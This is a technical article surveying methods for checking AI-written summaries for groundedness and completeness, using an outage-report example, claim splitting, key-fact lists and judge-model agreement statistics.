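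The strict alternative is to fail the whole summary if a single claim lacks support, as the FACTS benchmark does. The outage summary then fails because of the claim about the contractor, regardless of how the judge rates the refund claim. This rule suits summaries that people will act on without checking. But it treats the summary with the wrong day of the week the same as the one with the imaginary leak, and long summaries are more likely to fail because they contain more claims.

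*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tests a rule between these two. Its system, HallDetect, uses a small language model to copy out the summary's claims and an entailment classifier to check them. HallDetect cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives up to 31 passages of different lengths, and compares every claim with every passage. A claim's score is the highest probability of support in any passage minus the highest probability of contradiction in any passage.

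HallDetect combines the claim scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies all n scores and takes the nth root. One low score pulls this mean down further than it would an ordinary average. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the summary. Otherwise, it flags the summary if the mean is below about 0.5.

Suppose five of the outage summary's claims score 0.95. No passage supports or contradicts the contractor claim, so it scores close to zero, say 0.03. The ordinary average is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.53, which is just high enough to pass. If the contractor claim had scored −0.01, HallDetect would have flagged the summary at once. In a summary with 19 good claims and the same invented claim, the geometric mean would be 0.80. The rule is strict about contradictions but can pass a summary that contains an invented claim, particularly a long summary.

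A system can also delete doubtful claims and keep the rest. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each claim in an answer a relevance score and removes those below a threshold, which it sets using labeled examples. Deleting the mention of the contractor would repair the outage summary, but deleting the misleading refund claim would create an omission, leaving customers with no information about refunds. The relevance score is also a weak test of whether the retrieved text supports a claim. It measures how similar the claim is to the text so, like ROUGE, it can be high for a claim that contradicts the text.

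### How small errors add up

Under the strict rule, the judge's own mistakes also accumulate. Suppose a summary has 20 claims, all of them supported, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of supported claims. If its mistakes are independent, it passes all 20 claims with a probability of 0.97^20 = 0.54, so it wrongly flags 46% of such summaries. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to wrongly flag only 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%, of supported claims, which is one in 390.

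Even a 3% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested judges against human labels on 120 summaries, and GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at verifying facts was 77.4%. At that balanced accuracy, a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would miss 42% of the unsupported facts.

False alarms also make the judge look better at catching faulty summaries than it is. Suppose one of the 20 claims is unsupported, and the judge catches such claims 70% of the time. The chance that it flags the summary is 1 − 0.30 × 0.97^19 = 83%. But in 13% of cases, it misses the unsupported claim and flags the summary because of a sound one. A test that records only whether the judge flagged the summary counts these cases as successes. If the generator then rewrites only the sound claim, the unsupported claim stays in the summary.

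In practice, the mistakes are rarely independent. A judge that misreads a table may wrongly reject every claim based on it. The average number of false alarms stays at 0.6 per summary, but they fall on fewer summaries. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 21% on the tenth of summaries with difficult sources and 1% on the rest. The overall rate is still 3%, but the judge flags 26% of sound summaries instead of 46%. In the extreme case, where it gets every claim in a summary right or every claim wrong, it flags only 3%. A team can't calculate the share of sound summaries its judge will flag from the per-claim rate alone, so it has to measure that share on whole summaries.

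Checking flagged claims again can reduce false alarms, but correlation between the two checks makes this less effective. If the checks were independent, both would flag only 0.09% of sound claims, and the share of sound summaries flagged would fall from 46% to 1.8%. The share of unsupported claims caught would also fall, from 70% to 49%. A judge that misread the table the first time will probably misread it again, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

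These errors affect the average score much less. If the checker wrongly flags 3% of supported claims, fully grounded summaries score 97% on average, whatever their length, so a team can still use the average to compare generators.

HallDetect flags a summary if it finds even one bad claim, and this rule produces many false alarms. On QAGS-CNN/DM, a set of news summaries with human labels, it caught between 96% and 100% of the faulty summaries, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. On TofuEval, which contains summaries of dialogues, nearly four in five flags were false alarms. Oukelmoun and colleagues chose this balance on purpose, because in an audit a missed fault is worse than an unnecessary review.

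### Where splitting goes wrong

Some sentences lose their meaning when a splitter breaks them into separate claims. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example of a sentence stating that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. The claim "France has a population of 64.5 million" leaves out the date and the exclusion, which make the number right. Keeping the sentence as one claim preserves both, but then a wrong year makes the whole claim fail even if the population is correct.

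TriQua keeps the main statement and attaches each condition to it as a separate item. The judge sees all the items together but marks each one separately, so if a year is wrong, only that item fails. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 when the same claims had to pass or fail as a whole. The improvement is small, and biographies suit this format well because they contain many names and dates.

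*EVA-Score* (2024) deals with a related problem, in which several claims depend on the same detail. A splitter might turn one sentence into "The company issued refunds", "The company issued refunds by 5 March" and "The company issued refunds to 4,200 customers by 5 March". If the date is wrong, the second and third claims both fail, and one mistake counts twice. EVA-Score arranges such claims in a chain and has the judge check only what each one adds. It compares a summary with a reference summary instead of the source, but the same chain would work for either. EVA-Score also examines the causes of errors in 30 cases. Few came from the basic splitting, and most came from the checking and from a separate step that extracts relations across sentences.

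Splitting a sentence into claims can also lose the causal link between them. Suppose a summary states that no card data was exposed because the gateway was offline. The source supports both facts but doesn't connect them. If the splitter returns only those two facts, the sentence gets a perfect score even though its explanation is invented. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that methods of this kind often miss such relational facts, and it adds a step that looks for incomplete or missing claims before checking begins.

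Even if a splitter keeps every "because", checking the claims separately can miss a misleading order of events. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built false stories entirely from true statements by rearranging them. Claim-by-claim methods and judges that read the whole text both scored below 65% on a measure where guessing gets 50%, so dropping the splitter doesn't solve this problem.

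Other claims need evidence from several places. In a long report, the number of customers who paid twice and the number refunded might be pages apart. A search that returns only the passage about 3,900 refunds could make "All the customers who paid twice have received refunds" seem supported. Splitting a claim can also remove the words that connect one piece of evidence to the next. On HoVer, a collection of claims that need evidence from several documents, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models in the TriQua study had an F1 of 83.9 when it judged the claims whole, 83.6 with VeriScore's full sentences, and 77.7 with RefChecker's triples.

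The splitter may also drop or change a claim. If it left out the claim about the contractor, the outage summary would have five claims, and a judge that accepted the one about refunds would give the summary 100%. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitter that turns a model's faulty statement about Lanny Flaherty into his correct birth date. The judge then approves a claim that the model never made. To prevent such corrections, HallDetect's splitter copies claims word for word. But copied claims keep their pronouns, and Oukelmoun and colleagues say their system's main weakness is pronouns separated from the nouns they refer to.

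Invented claims are uncommon with a strong splitter, but their rate varies with the material. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had two large models check whether extracted claims followed from the text they came from. For biographies, over 99% did with every splitter. For long answers on subjects such as virology and business, 7% to 9% of RefChecker's claims didn't follow, compared with 3% to 4% of VeriScore's and about 2% of TriQua's. VeriScore sometimes added context that the text didn't contain. If the source doesn't support the added context, a sound summary fails even when the judge makes no mistake. Over 20 claims, these failures accumulate just as the judge's errors do.

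### Whether splitting beats judging the whole

Splitting a summary into claims improves the explanation of a verdict, but it doesn't reliably improve the verdict. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) notes that some studies had found gains and others losses. More recent experiments have also had mixed results, and the differences between them suggest when splitting is worthwhile.

The clearest evidence against it comes from the TriQua study. Its authors tested two Qwen3.5 models on ClearFacts, a collection of short, difficult claims that come with their evidence. Each model judged the claims whole and also after splitting them in three ways. These are the F1 scores:

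| Method | Qwen3.5 397B | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Both models did best when they judged each claim whole. Splitting claims into parts did worse mainly because, under the strict rule, one rejected part was enough to fail a sound claim. Some of the gap comes from faults in the test, as a review of 50 errors found many wrong or ambiguous labels. The test also favours whole judgements because its claims are short and the judge is given the evidence, whereas a judge could overlook much more in a summary of 30 claims.

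Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared having a judge model split an answer into claims with having it apply a rubric to the whole answer. Both methods used similarly detailed prompts and a single call. Four judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, read a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labelled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported.

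On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several right answers, splitting was between 7 and 16 percentage points less accurate. Half of the candidates gave only some of the right answers, and their correct label was "partially supported". A judge that splits such a candidate into claims finds every claim true, and no claim covers the missing answers. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers. This is a failure to measure completeness, so it is weak evidence against using splitting to check groundedness.

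On TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates contradict the reference, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge and clearly more accurate for two of them, by about 3 points each. Zhang also relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. With those labels, splitting was more accurate for all three judges tested, but only by one or two answers. These tests all used answers to questions, and the "supported" candidates were exact copies of the reference, so real summaries would be harder to judge.

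HallDetect's results on news summaries suggest that splitting a summary into claims works better than checking it whole. When the same entailment classifier compared the whole summary with the whole article, 83% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 52% of the faulty summaries. HallDetect caught nearly all of them but raised many more false alarms, and F1 rose from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.77. HallDetect also splits the article into passages, so the gain may not come from splitting the summary.

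The same study prompted the small language models to reason about the whole summary and give a verdict, and their F1 ranged from 0.32 to 0.59. These models date from 2024, and the researchers had compressed them to run on a home graphics card, so the result is relevant mainly to teams with very little computing power. A later section covers another comparison on summaries, from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

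Splitting a summary into claims probably adds little accuracy when the summary is short and the judge is strong. It is more useful when the summary is long, the judge is weak, or a person reviewing the flags needs to know which claim failed.

### Splitting the criterion instead of the summary

A judge can also assess the whole summary by answering several narrow questions about it. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) introduced BINEVAL, which replaces a broad criterion such as groundedness with a list of yes-or-no questions. For the outage summary, the questions might include "Does the source name everyone the summary blames?" and "Do all the numbers match the source?" *CheckEval* (2024) had already used such checklists with 12 models and found that they made the judges more consistent with one another.

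In BINEVAL, a model turns the task instructions into a list of requirements, then turns each requirement into yes-or-no questions. The judge answers each question independently, and the score for a criterion is the share of "yes" answers. Because the questions come from the task and not from the summary, a longer summary doesn't lead to more questions, and false alarms don't accumulate with length as they do for claims. But the judge again has to search the whole summary to answer each question. The score is also still an average, so one "no" about a serious error can have little effect when there are many "yes" answers.

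Cho and colleagues tested BINEVAL on SummEval, the dialogue collection Topical-Chat, and QAGS, which covers the groundedness of news summaries. They compared it with older measures such as ROUGE, as well as G-Eval and UniEval, which asks one yes-or-no question per criterion. With Claude answering the questions, BINEVAL's average rank correlation with human scores on SummEval was 0.563. G-Eval had reached 0.514 with GPT-4, a much older model, so some of the difference may come from the judge rather than the method. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, reports a fairer comparison, in which BINEVAL also beat G-Eval and UniEval with the weaker gpt-oss model.

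The largest gain on SummEval was in groundedness. On QAGS, BINEVAL's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.604 on average, with 0.665 for summaries of CNN articles and 0.543 for the one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Its average rank correlation on QAGS was the highest, narrowly ahead of G-Eval's.

The list of answers can also help repair prompts. In one experiment, a stronger model answered the same questions, and the researchers used its disagreements with a weaker judge to rewrite that judge's prompt. The weaker judge's correlation with human scores for groundedness rose by 0.136.

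BINEVAL did worst on relevance, the selection of important content. G-Eval with GPT-4 still did better there, and rewriting the prompts didn't help. NotesByLex suggests that such a broad judgement is hard to split into independent questions. Questions written before anyone has read the source also can't cover details such as the 300 customers who are still waiting, so the judge needs a list of the source's key facts.

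## Checking what a summary leaves out

To check a claim, a judge takes a sentence from the summary and looks for support in the source. It can't start from a sentence in the summary when checking for omissions. For example, the outage summary doesn't mention the 300 customers who are still waiting, so the judge has to find that fact in the source, decide that it matters, and confirm that the summary omits it. A groundedness check doesn't require the judge to decide what matters. A completeness check does because a summary should leave out most of the source, and a missing fact is a fault only if the reader needed it.

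### Why omissions are hard to find

Models have trouble finding omissions even when the task doesn't require judging what is important. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and lists of code changes with about a tenth of the lines removed. Each model was given both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%.

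The researchers also inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all found the inserted lines with an F1 of nearly 99.5%. For finding lines missing from poems, their F1 scores were 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8%, respectively.

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss omissions because of the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant earlier tokens as it writes. Attention can pick out the tokens of an inserted line, but a missing line has none. Their explanation is supported by the fact that scores rose by 35.7% on average when they put a marker wherever a line was missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They point out that a judge can't use this fix, because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already know what was missing. The models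 in AbsenceBench are old, but Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer ones.

A text can also read smoothly with much of its content gone. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) deleted steps from the middle of 450 correct solutions to mathematical problems and had three models judge how complete the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the models' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3, while the reference score was 2.17. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people, and GPT-4.1 could see the deleted steps. The judges' scores also correlated weakly with the reference ranking, at 0.33 at best. The judges had no original to compare with, so their task was harder than checking a summary against its source. Still, a judge that relies on how well a summary reads would also score incomplete summaries too high.

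### Listing the key facts

The usual remedy is to write down what the summary should contain before checking it. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one piece of information and involves at most two or three entities. The judge receives a list of key facts and the summary, with its sentences numbered. For each key fact, it answers whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary and, if so, from which sentences. The score is the recall from the first section, counted in key facts:

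completeness = key facts found in the summary / all key facts

This reverses claim-by-claim checking by treating the key facts as the claims and the summary as the text that has to support them. The checking model looks for one specific fact at a time rather than judging broadly whether anything is missing.

The outage report has six key facts. The summary covers four of them: the configuration change, the date, the 4,200 double charges and the safety of the card data. It partly covers the fifth, since it mentions refunds but not that 3,900 customers had them by 5 March. It omits the sixth, that 300 customers are still waiting. If the judge can answer only yes or no, it will score completeness as 4/6 (67%) if it rejects the partly covered fact and 5/6 (83%) if it accepts it.

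Yuan, Rastogi and colleagues avoid this in *Evaluate Summarization in Fine-Granularity* (2024) by letting the judge answer "partially", which earns half a point. The outage summary then scores 4.5/6, or 75%. Their judge can also answer "contradict", because it might otherwise count a fact as present when the summary mentions the subject but gets the fact wrong. That answer would suit the fact about the 300 customers, since most readers will take "refunds have been issued" to mean that nobody is still waiting. A contradiction earns no points, like an omission, but it shows that the generator has to correct a sentence rather than just add one.

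FineSurE uses the same matches to measure conciseness, which is the share of the summary's sentences that convey at least one key fact. All three sentences of the outage summary do, so it scores 100%, even though the mention of the contractor is unnecessary as well as invented. Because the score counts whole sentences, it can't detect an unnecessary phrase in a sentence that also conveys a key fact.

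### Where the list comes from

The completeness score depends heavily on the list of key facts. In tests on news summaries, FineSurE's scores had a correlation of 0.688 with human scores when people wrote the key facts, and 0.571 when GPT-4 extracted them. G-Eval, which uses no list, reached 0.314. That comparison is a little unfair because it used G-Eval's coherence score in place of a completeness score, but FineSurE also did better than versions of G-Eval adapted to the task.

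Matching facts to a summary seems to be the easier part. Song and colleagues found that the judge's yes-or-no answers on single key facts agreed with human answers about as well as the human annotators agreed with one another (0.65 and 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 30 medical notes with facts taken from notes by human experts. Its agreement with human reviewers was higher for completeness (kappa 0.81) than for correctness (0.54).

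People don't always agree on which facts a summary should include. Yuan and colleagues took a set of news articles that each had several human-written summaries, and kept only the facts that appeared in at least five of an article's summaries. Two of the articles had no such facts.

When a judge has to write its own list of key facts, the list may be too easy for a summary to cover. In *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*, Gong, Ai and colleagues scored summaries that three GPT models wrote of long meetings. The models' completeness was between 55% and 78% when measured against key facts from human-written summaries, but between 81% and 99.9% when measured against key facts that a judge had extracted from the transcript.

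Gong and colleagues attribute the high scores to models favouring their own content. Short lists of key facts may also raise the scores. GPT-4 extracted about 13 key facts from one meeting, whether the limit was 16 or 100. A meeting with hundreds of turns contains far more than 13 facts, and the few that one model picks are probably those that another model would put in a summary. In the outage example, if the judge's list left out the 300 waiting customers, the summary would score 4.5/5, or 90%, and the check would miss the most serious omission.

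Human-written references also have gaps. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of medical consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 differences per note. In the first collection, more than half of the differences were missing facts, which would also be missing from any list drawn from those notes.

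Gong and colleagues' own method, CREAM, needs neither a reference summary nor the transcript. The judge extracts key facts from two competing summaries taken together, then checks how many of them each summary contains. CREAM uses the results of many such comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, as in chess. It ranked the three GPT models in the same order as an evaluation based on the human-written summaries, for both completeness and conciseness. However, the test covered only three models, and CREAM can't detect a fact that both summaries leave out, such as the 300 customers, because it takes its key facts only from those summaries.

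Only some of these lists exist when a system has just written a summary:

| Source of the key facts | Available at run time? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person who has read the source | Rarely | Takes up the time that the summary should save |
| A reference summary | No | May itself be incomplete |
| Competing summaries | Yes, if the system generates more than one | Can't contain a fact that all of them omit |
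| The judge, reading the source | Yes | May leave out what the reader needs |

A run-time check therefore usually depends on a list that the judge itself extracts from the source. It should do this before it sees the summary, so that the summary can't influence what goes on the list. When the sources are all of one kind, people can still help by writing a template. A team that summarises outage reports could write one with fields for the cause, the number of people affected and anything still unresolved, and the judge would fill it in for each report. The field for unresolved problems would lead the judge to the 300 customers.

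### Deciding which facts matter most

A score that weights all key facts equally counts the date of the outage as much as the 300 unpaid customers. A team can instead give each key fact its own weight, then divide the total weight of the facts the summary covers by the total weight of all key facts. A partly covered fact counts for half its weight. In this table, a support desk gives the two refund facts three times the weight of the others, and an engineer investigating the fault does the same for the cause and the date.

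| Key fact | Covered? | Equal weights | Support desk | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A configuration change took the gateway down | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The gateway went down on 3 March | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4,200 customers paid twice | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3,900 customers had refunds by 5 March | Partly | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 300 customers are still waiting | No | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| No card data was exposed | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
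| **Completeness** | | **75%** | **55%** | **85%** |

The same summary can be fairly complete for an engineer but leave out much of what a support desk needs. The judge's instructions therefore have to specify the reader, which can't be determined from the source alone.

Judges also disagree about which details are important unless they have written definitions. Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and their agreement was low (kappa 0.177). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.662, but both the models and the details were different, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

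An average can hide a single serious omission in a long list of facts, even if the weights are good. Fox and colleagues' system checked about 38 facts per note. On average, sound notes covered 95.3% of them and notes with a known omission covered 92.9%, so a pass mark could barely separate the two groups. The researchers then used the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a fact graded critical. This caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, compared with 7.6% for the average score at the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

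The rule works only if few facts count as critical. When Fox and colleagues also flagged notes that lacked a supporting fact, sensitivity rose to 59.0%. The false-alarm rate also rose, to 35.7%, because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

The facts most worth marking as critical are those that change the meaning of something the summary includes. The source supports the refund clause, which misleads only because the summary omits the 300 exceptions. Clinical notes have the same problem when they omit expressions of doubt. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician told the patient "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. Exceptions, conditions and expressions of doubt are short, so a generator can easily drop them while shortening a text. A prompt that extracts key facts should ask for them explicitly.

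Some rubrics penalise a contradiction more than an omission. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes one called GAMUT, in which experts sort the required content into tiers of importance and a program turns their work into a yes-or-no checklist. Penalising contradictions more makes sense when a reader can tell that something is missing and look it up. A support agent who reads that refunds have gone out has no reason to look further, so an omission there deserves the same penalty as a contradiction.

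### How often judges catch omissions

Judge models' ratings match people's less closely on completeness than on errors, even when people have written the list of facts to look for. Cheng and colleagues tested this on answers to questions about images in FACTS Multimodal, part of their benchmark. For each question, human annotators listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. The judge and human raters then each assessed which essential facts an answer contained. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.64.

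To turn the scores into verdicts, Cheng and colleagues set a threshold at half of the essential facts. The judge caught 82.6% of the incomplete answers but also flagged 35.8% of the complete ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. Its macro-F1 was 72.3, compared with 78.2 for a judge that looked for contradictions. The threshold is lenient. If the essential facts about the outage were the double charges, the 300 waiting customers and the safety of the card data, the summary would cover two of the three and pass.

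The gap was wider in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of answers to patients' questions about their eyes. Two models judged each answer, and a third broke ties. The study compared their verdicts with those of a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee on 640 answers.

| Kappa between | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and senior specialist | 0.788 | 0.436 |
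| Judge and trainee | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| Senior specialist and trainee | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The two doctors also agreed less about completeness than about accuracy, so part of the difficulty is that completeness is harder to judge. But the judge's ratings agreed with the specialist's more closely than the trainee's did on accuracy, and less closely on completeness. The study counted an answer as complete if it addressed every medical question in the patient's message. The answers didn't summarise a source document, and a judge checking a summary has more text to search than a patient's message.

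Two other medical studies suggest how much a specific list helps. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether judges using general rubrics could separate complete from incomplete chatbot answers. On the MedExpert collection, a randomly chosen complete answer outscored a randomly chosen incomplete one between 49% and 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) used criteria written for each patient's case. Its judge agreed with clinicians 80.1% of the time, and clinicians agreed with one another 84.0% of the time. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, because the patient-specific criteria covered more than completeness and the agreement figures aren't corrected for chance.

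The most detailed test on summaries is by Fox and colleagues, who used clinical notes, which summarize consultations. They took notes that they had checked against the transcript and made one change to each, removing a fact in 293 cases and adding or altering one in 202. They then measured how often a judge scored the faulty version below the sound one, counting a tie as half. For eight simple judges, which differed in their instructions, type of answer and number of attempts, the rates were 79% to 94% for additions and alterations but 50% to 63% for omissions. Guessing would give 50%.

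In practice, a judge sees only one version of a summary and has to flag it or pass it. These are the results for several methods on that task:

| Method | Sensitivity to omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about groundedness and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average of eight scores for groundedness and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| About 62 extracted facts, flag if any isn't fully covered | 99.0% | 98.7% |
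| About 38 graded facts, flag if a critical one is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks each, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Adding completeness to the judge's instructions mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were faulty. A judge that requires every fact on a long list, such as the list of 62, rejects nearly all notes, because no normal note contains everything in a transcript.

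Only the last two methods in the table are usable. In the method with graded facts, one call extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note, another removes weak facts and grades the rest, and the judge then checks each fact separately. The single prompt came from a program that rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. It told the judge to list and check dozens of facts, so it worked poorly until the researchers gave the judge room to reason. The single prompt catches more omissions than the method with graded facts, but it returns only a score, while the other method names the missing fact.

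Most of the benefit came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score correctly ranked 57% of the pairs with omissions. Putting the list of facts in its prompt raised this to 63%, and requiring a verdict on every fact raised it to 79%. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the judge that gave one overall score from 57% to 67%, but it also made judges better at finding additions, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting additions remained.

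The 37% sensitivity understates how well the single prompt could work on ordinary summaries. In 57 of the 293 notes, the removed fact still appeared in full under another heading. Such an omission matters in a medical record because a doctor may read only one section, but a reader of a short summary would still find the fact. The prompt caught only 7% of these omissions, but 53% of those where the fact was completely gone. It also caught 59% of the omissions graded critical.

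The prompt's rule was to flag any note that scored below 10 out of 10, and over 90% of the sound notes in the test set scored 10. Among real notes from commercial products that a panel had cleared, only 55.8% scored 10, so the rule would have flagged 44% of them. Fox works for Composo, a company that runs its own judge, and one of the study's authors did the medical validation. The eight simple judges all ran on one GPT model with no reasoning. When the researchers gave one of their prompts to a Gemini model that does reason, it caught about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%.

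People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review the messages. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, but they caught about the same share of the factual errors.

### The pull between groundedness and completeness

*TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper on training small models to write more faithful summaries, found that groundedness fell as summaries got longer. A generator checked only for groundedness can therefore improve its results by writing less. For example, the outage report fully supports the summary "A payment problem in March affected some customers", but that summary doesn't fully cover any of the six key facts.

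The FACTS Grounding benchmark disqualifies any response that doesn't address the user's request. If the user asked for a summary of the incident, this eligibility check should reject the sentence about a payment problem. It would probably accept the original outage summary, which addresses the request but omits one important fact. Finding a specific omission still requires a list of the facts the summary should include.

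Lakara and colleagues instead average groundedness and completeness. Groundedness is the share of supported claims. For completeness, GPT-4o compares the summary with a reference and gives it a score from 1 to 5, which is converted to a fraction. Before training, their smallest model had 0.72 for groundedness and about 0.51 for completeness, an average of 0.62. A system that copied one sentence from the source would have perfect groundedness, so even with the lowest completeness score, which counts as 0.2, it would average 0.60, almost the same as the model.

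A harmonic mean, as in F1, separates the two much better: the small model would score 0.60 and the copied sentence 0.33. But any single number, including Microsoft's mixed 1-to-5 score, lets strength in one quality make up for weakness in the other.

FACTS Multimodal requires an answer to pass both checks, one for coverage and one for contradictions, and its results show why neither is enough alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% of answers against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (58.8% against 64.7%), so the two checks would rank the models in opposite orders. Only 46.9% of Gemini's answers and 44.1% of GPT-5's passed both.

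A summary can be grounded and complete but still padded. In Gong and colleagues' meeting summaries, GPT-4o scored highest of the three models on completeness (77.9%) and lowest on conciseness (48.8%). A length limit prevents padding, but the critical facts then have to fit within it. If a team allows fifty words and marks twenty facts as critical, the judge will flag even the best possible summary.

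## How closely judges agree with human readers

Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark relies on model judges, so Cheng and colleagues compared several of them with human raters before releasing its second version in December 2025. The benchmark includes requests for summaries, and its documents are up to 32,000 tokens long. The raters had judged whether 320 long responses were grounded. The best of the 13 combinations of judge and prompt had a macro-F1 of only 65.3%. A judge that passed every response would have scored 44.1%.

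Macro-F1 doesn't show how many faults a judge catches, but the published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts. They fit a set of 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses. GPT-5, with the second of two prompts, passed 72.62% of the grounded responses, which is 183. Of all the responses it passed, 89.27% were grounded, so it passed 205 in total, and the other 22 were ungrounded. It therefore caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 69 of the 252 grounded ones. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

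| Judge and prompt | Faults caught (of 68) | False alarms (of 252) | Precision of flags | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, second prompt | 46 | 69 | 40% | 71.6% | 70% |
| GPT-5, first prompt | 19 | 18 | 51% | 79.1% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second prompt | 33 | 42 | 44% | 75.9% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first prompt | 10 | 3 | 77% | 80.9% | 57% |
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | no flags | 78.8% | 50% |

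GPT-5 with the second prompt was less accurate than a judge that passes everything. Only four of the 13 combinations of model and prompt were more accurate than such a judge, and none of the four caught more than 23 of the 68 faults. Cheng and colleagues chose GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with the second prompt, for their macro-F1, and balanced accuracy supports the choice.

Even so, a team that held back every response GPT-5 flagged would lose over a third of all responses, most of them not faulty, and would still publish a third of the faulty ones. These estimates are rough because there were only 68 faulty responses, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 78%. The chosen judges' scores are also probably slightly too high, since those judges were selected as the best of 13 on the same responses.

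The second prompt differs only slightly from the first, but with GPT-5 it caught 27 more faults and raised 51 more false alarms. About 35% of those 78 extra flags were right, compared with the 21% expected from flagging at random, so the extra flags were more accurate than chance. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same change in wording reduced the faults caught from 23 to 7 and the false alarms from 24 to 13.

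*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports an even larger effect of the prompt. On one set of responses, GPT-5 mini made 119 mistakes with one prompt, 117 of them in the same direction. With another prompt it made 56, with 32 in one direction and 24 in the other, and kappa rose from 0.19 to 0.63. An agreement figure therefore applies only to a judge used with a particular prompt, and a team that rewrites the prompt can't rely on the old figure.

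### Where judges do as well as people

Croxford and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.818 between o3-mini and clinicians, the result people cite most often in favour of judges. Their test set had 40 summaries of patients' records, each covering three to five earlier visits. Seven evaluators had scored the summaries on nine attributes, such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, nearly all on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge used the same rubric, with five worked examples. When it replaced one of the human evaluators, agreement within the group didn't change significantly. On a second task, with 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses, the correlation was 0.710.

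This design makes the agreement look stronger than it would be in a run-time check, partly because the figure compares the median of seven human scores with the median of seven runs of the judge. Using medians removes much of the random variation on both sides, but a run-time check would usually run the judge only once.

The other is that the figure pools all nine attributes. Suppose the clinicians and the judge both give nearly every summary about 4 for organisation and about 2 for how well it combines information. The gap between those two scores alone produces a variance of 1. If the raters' disagreement adds 0.25, the intraclass correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.8, even if the judge can't distinguish a well-organised summary from a badly organised one. The real data surely contain more information than this, but the pooled figure doesn't show how often the judge detected an invented diagnosis.

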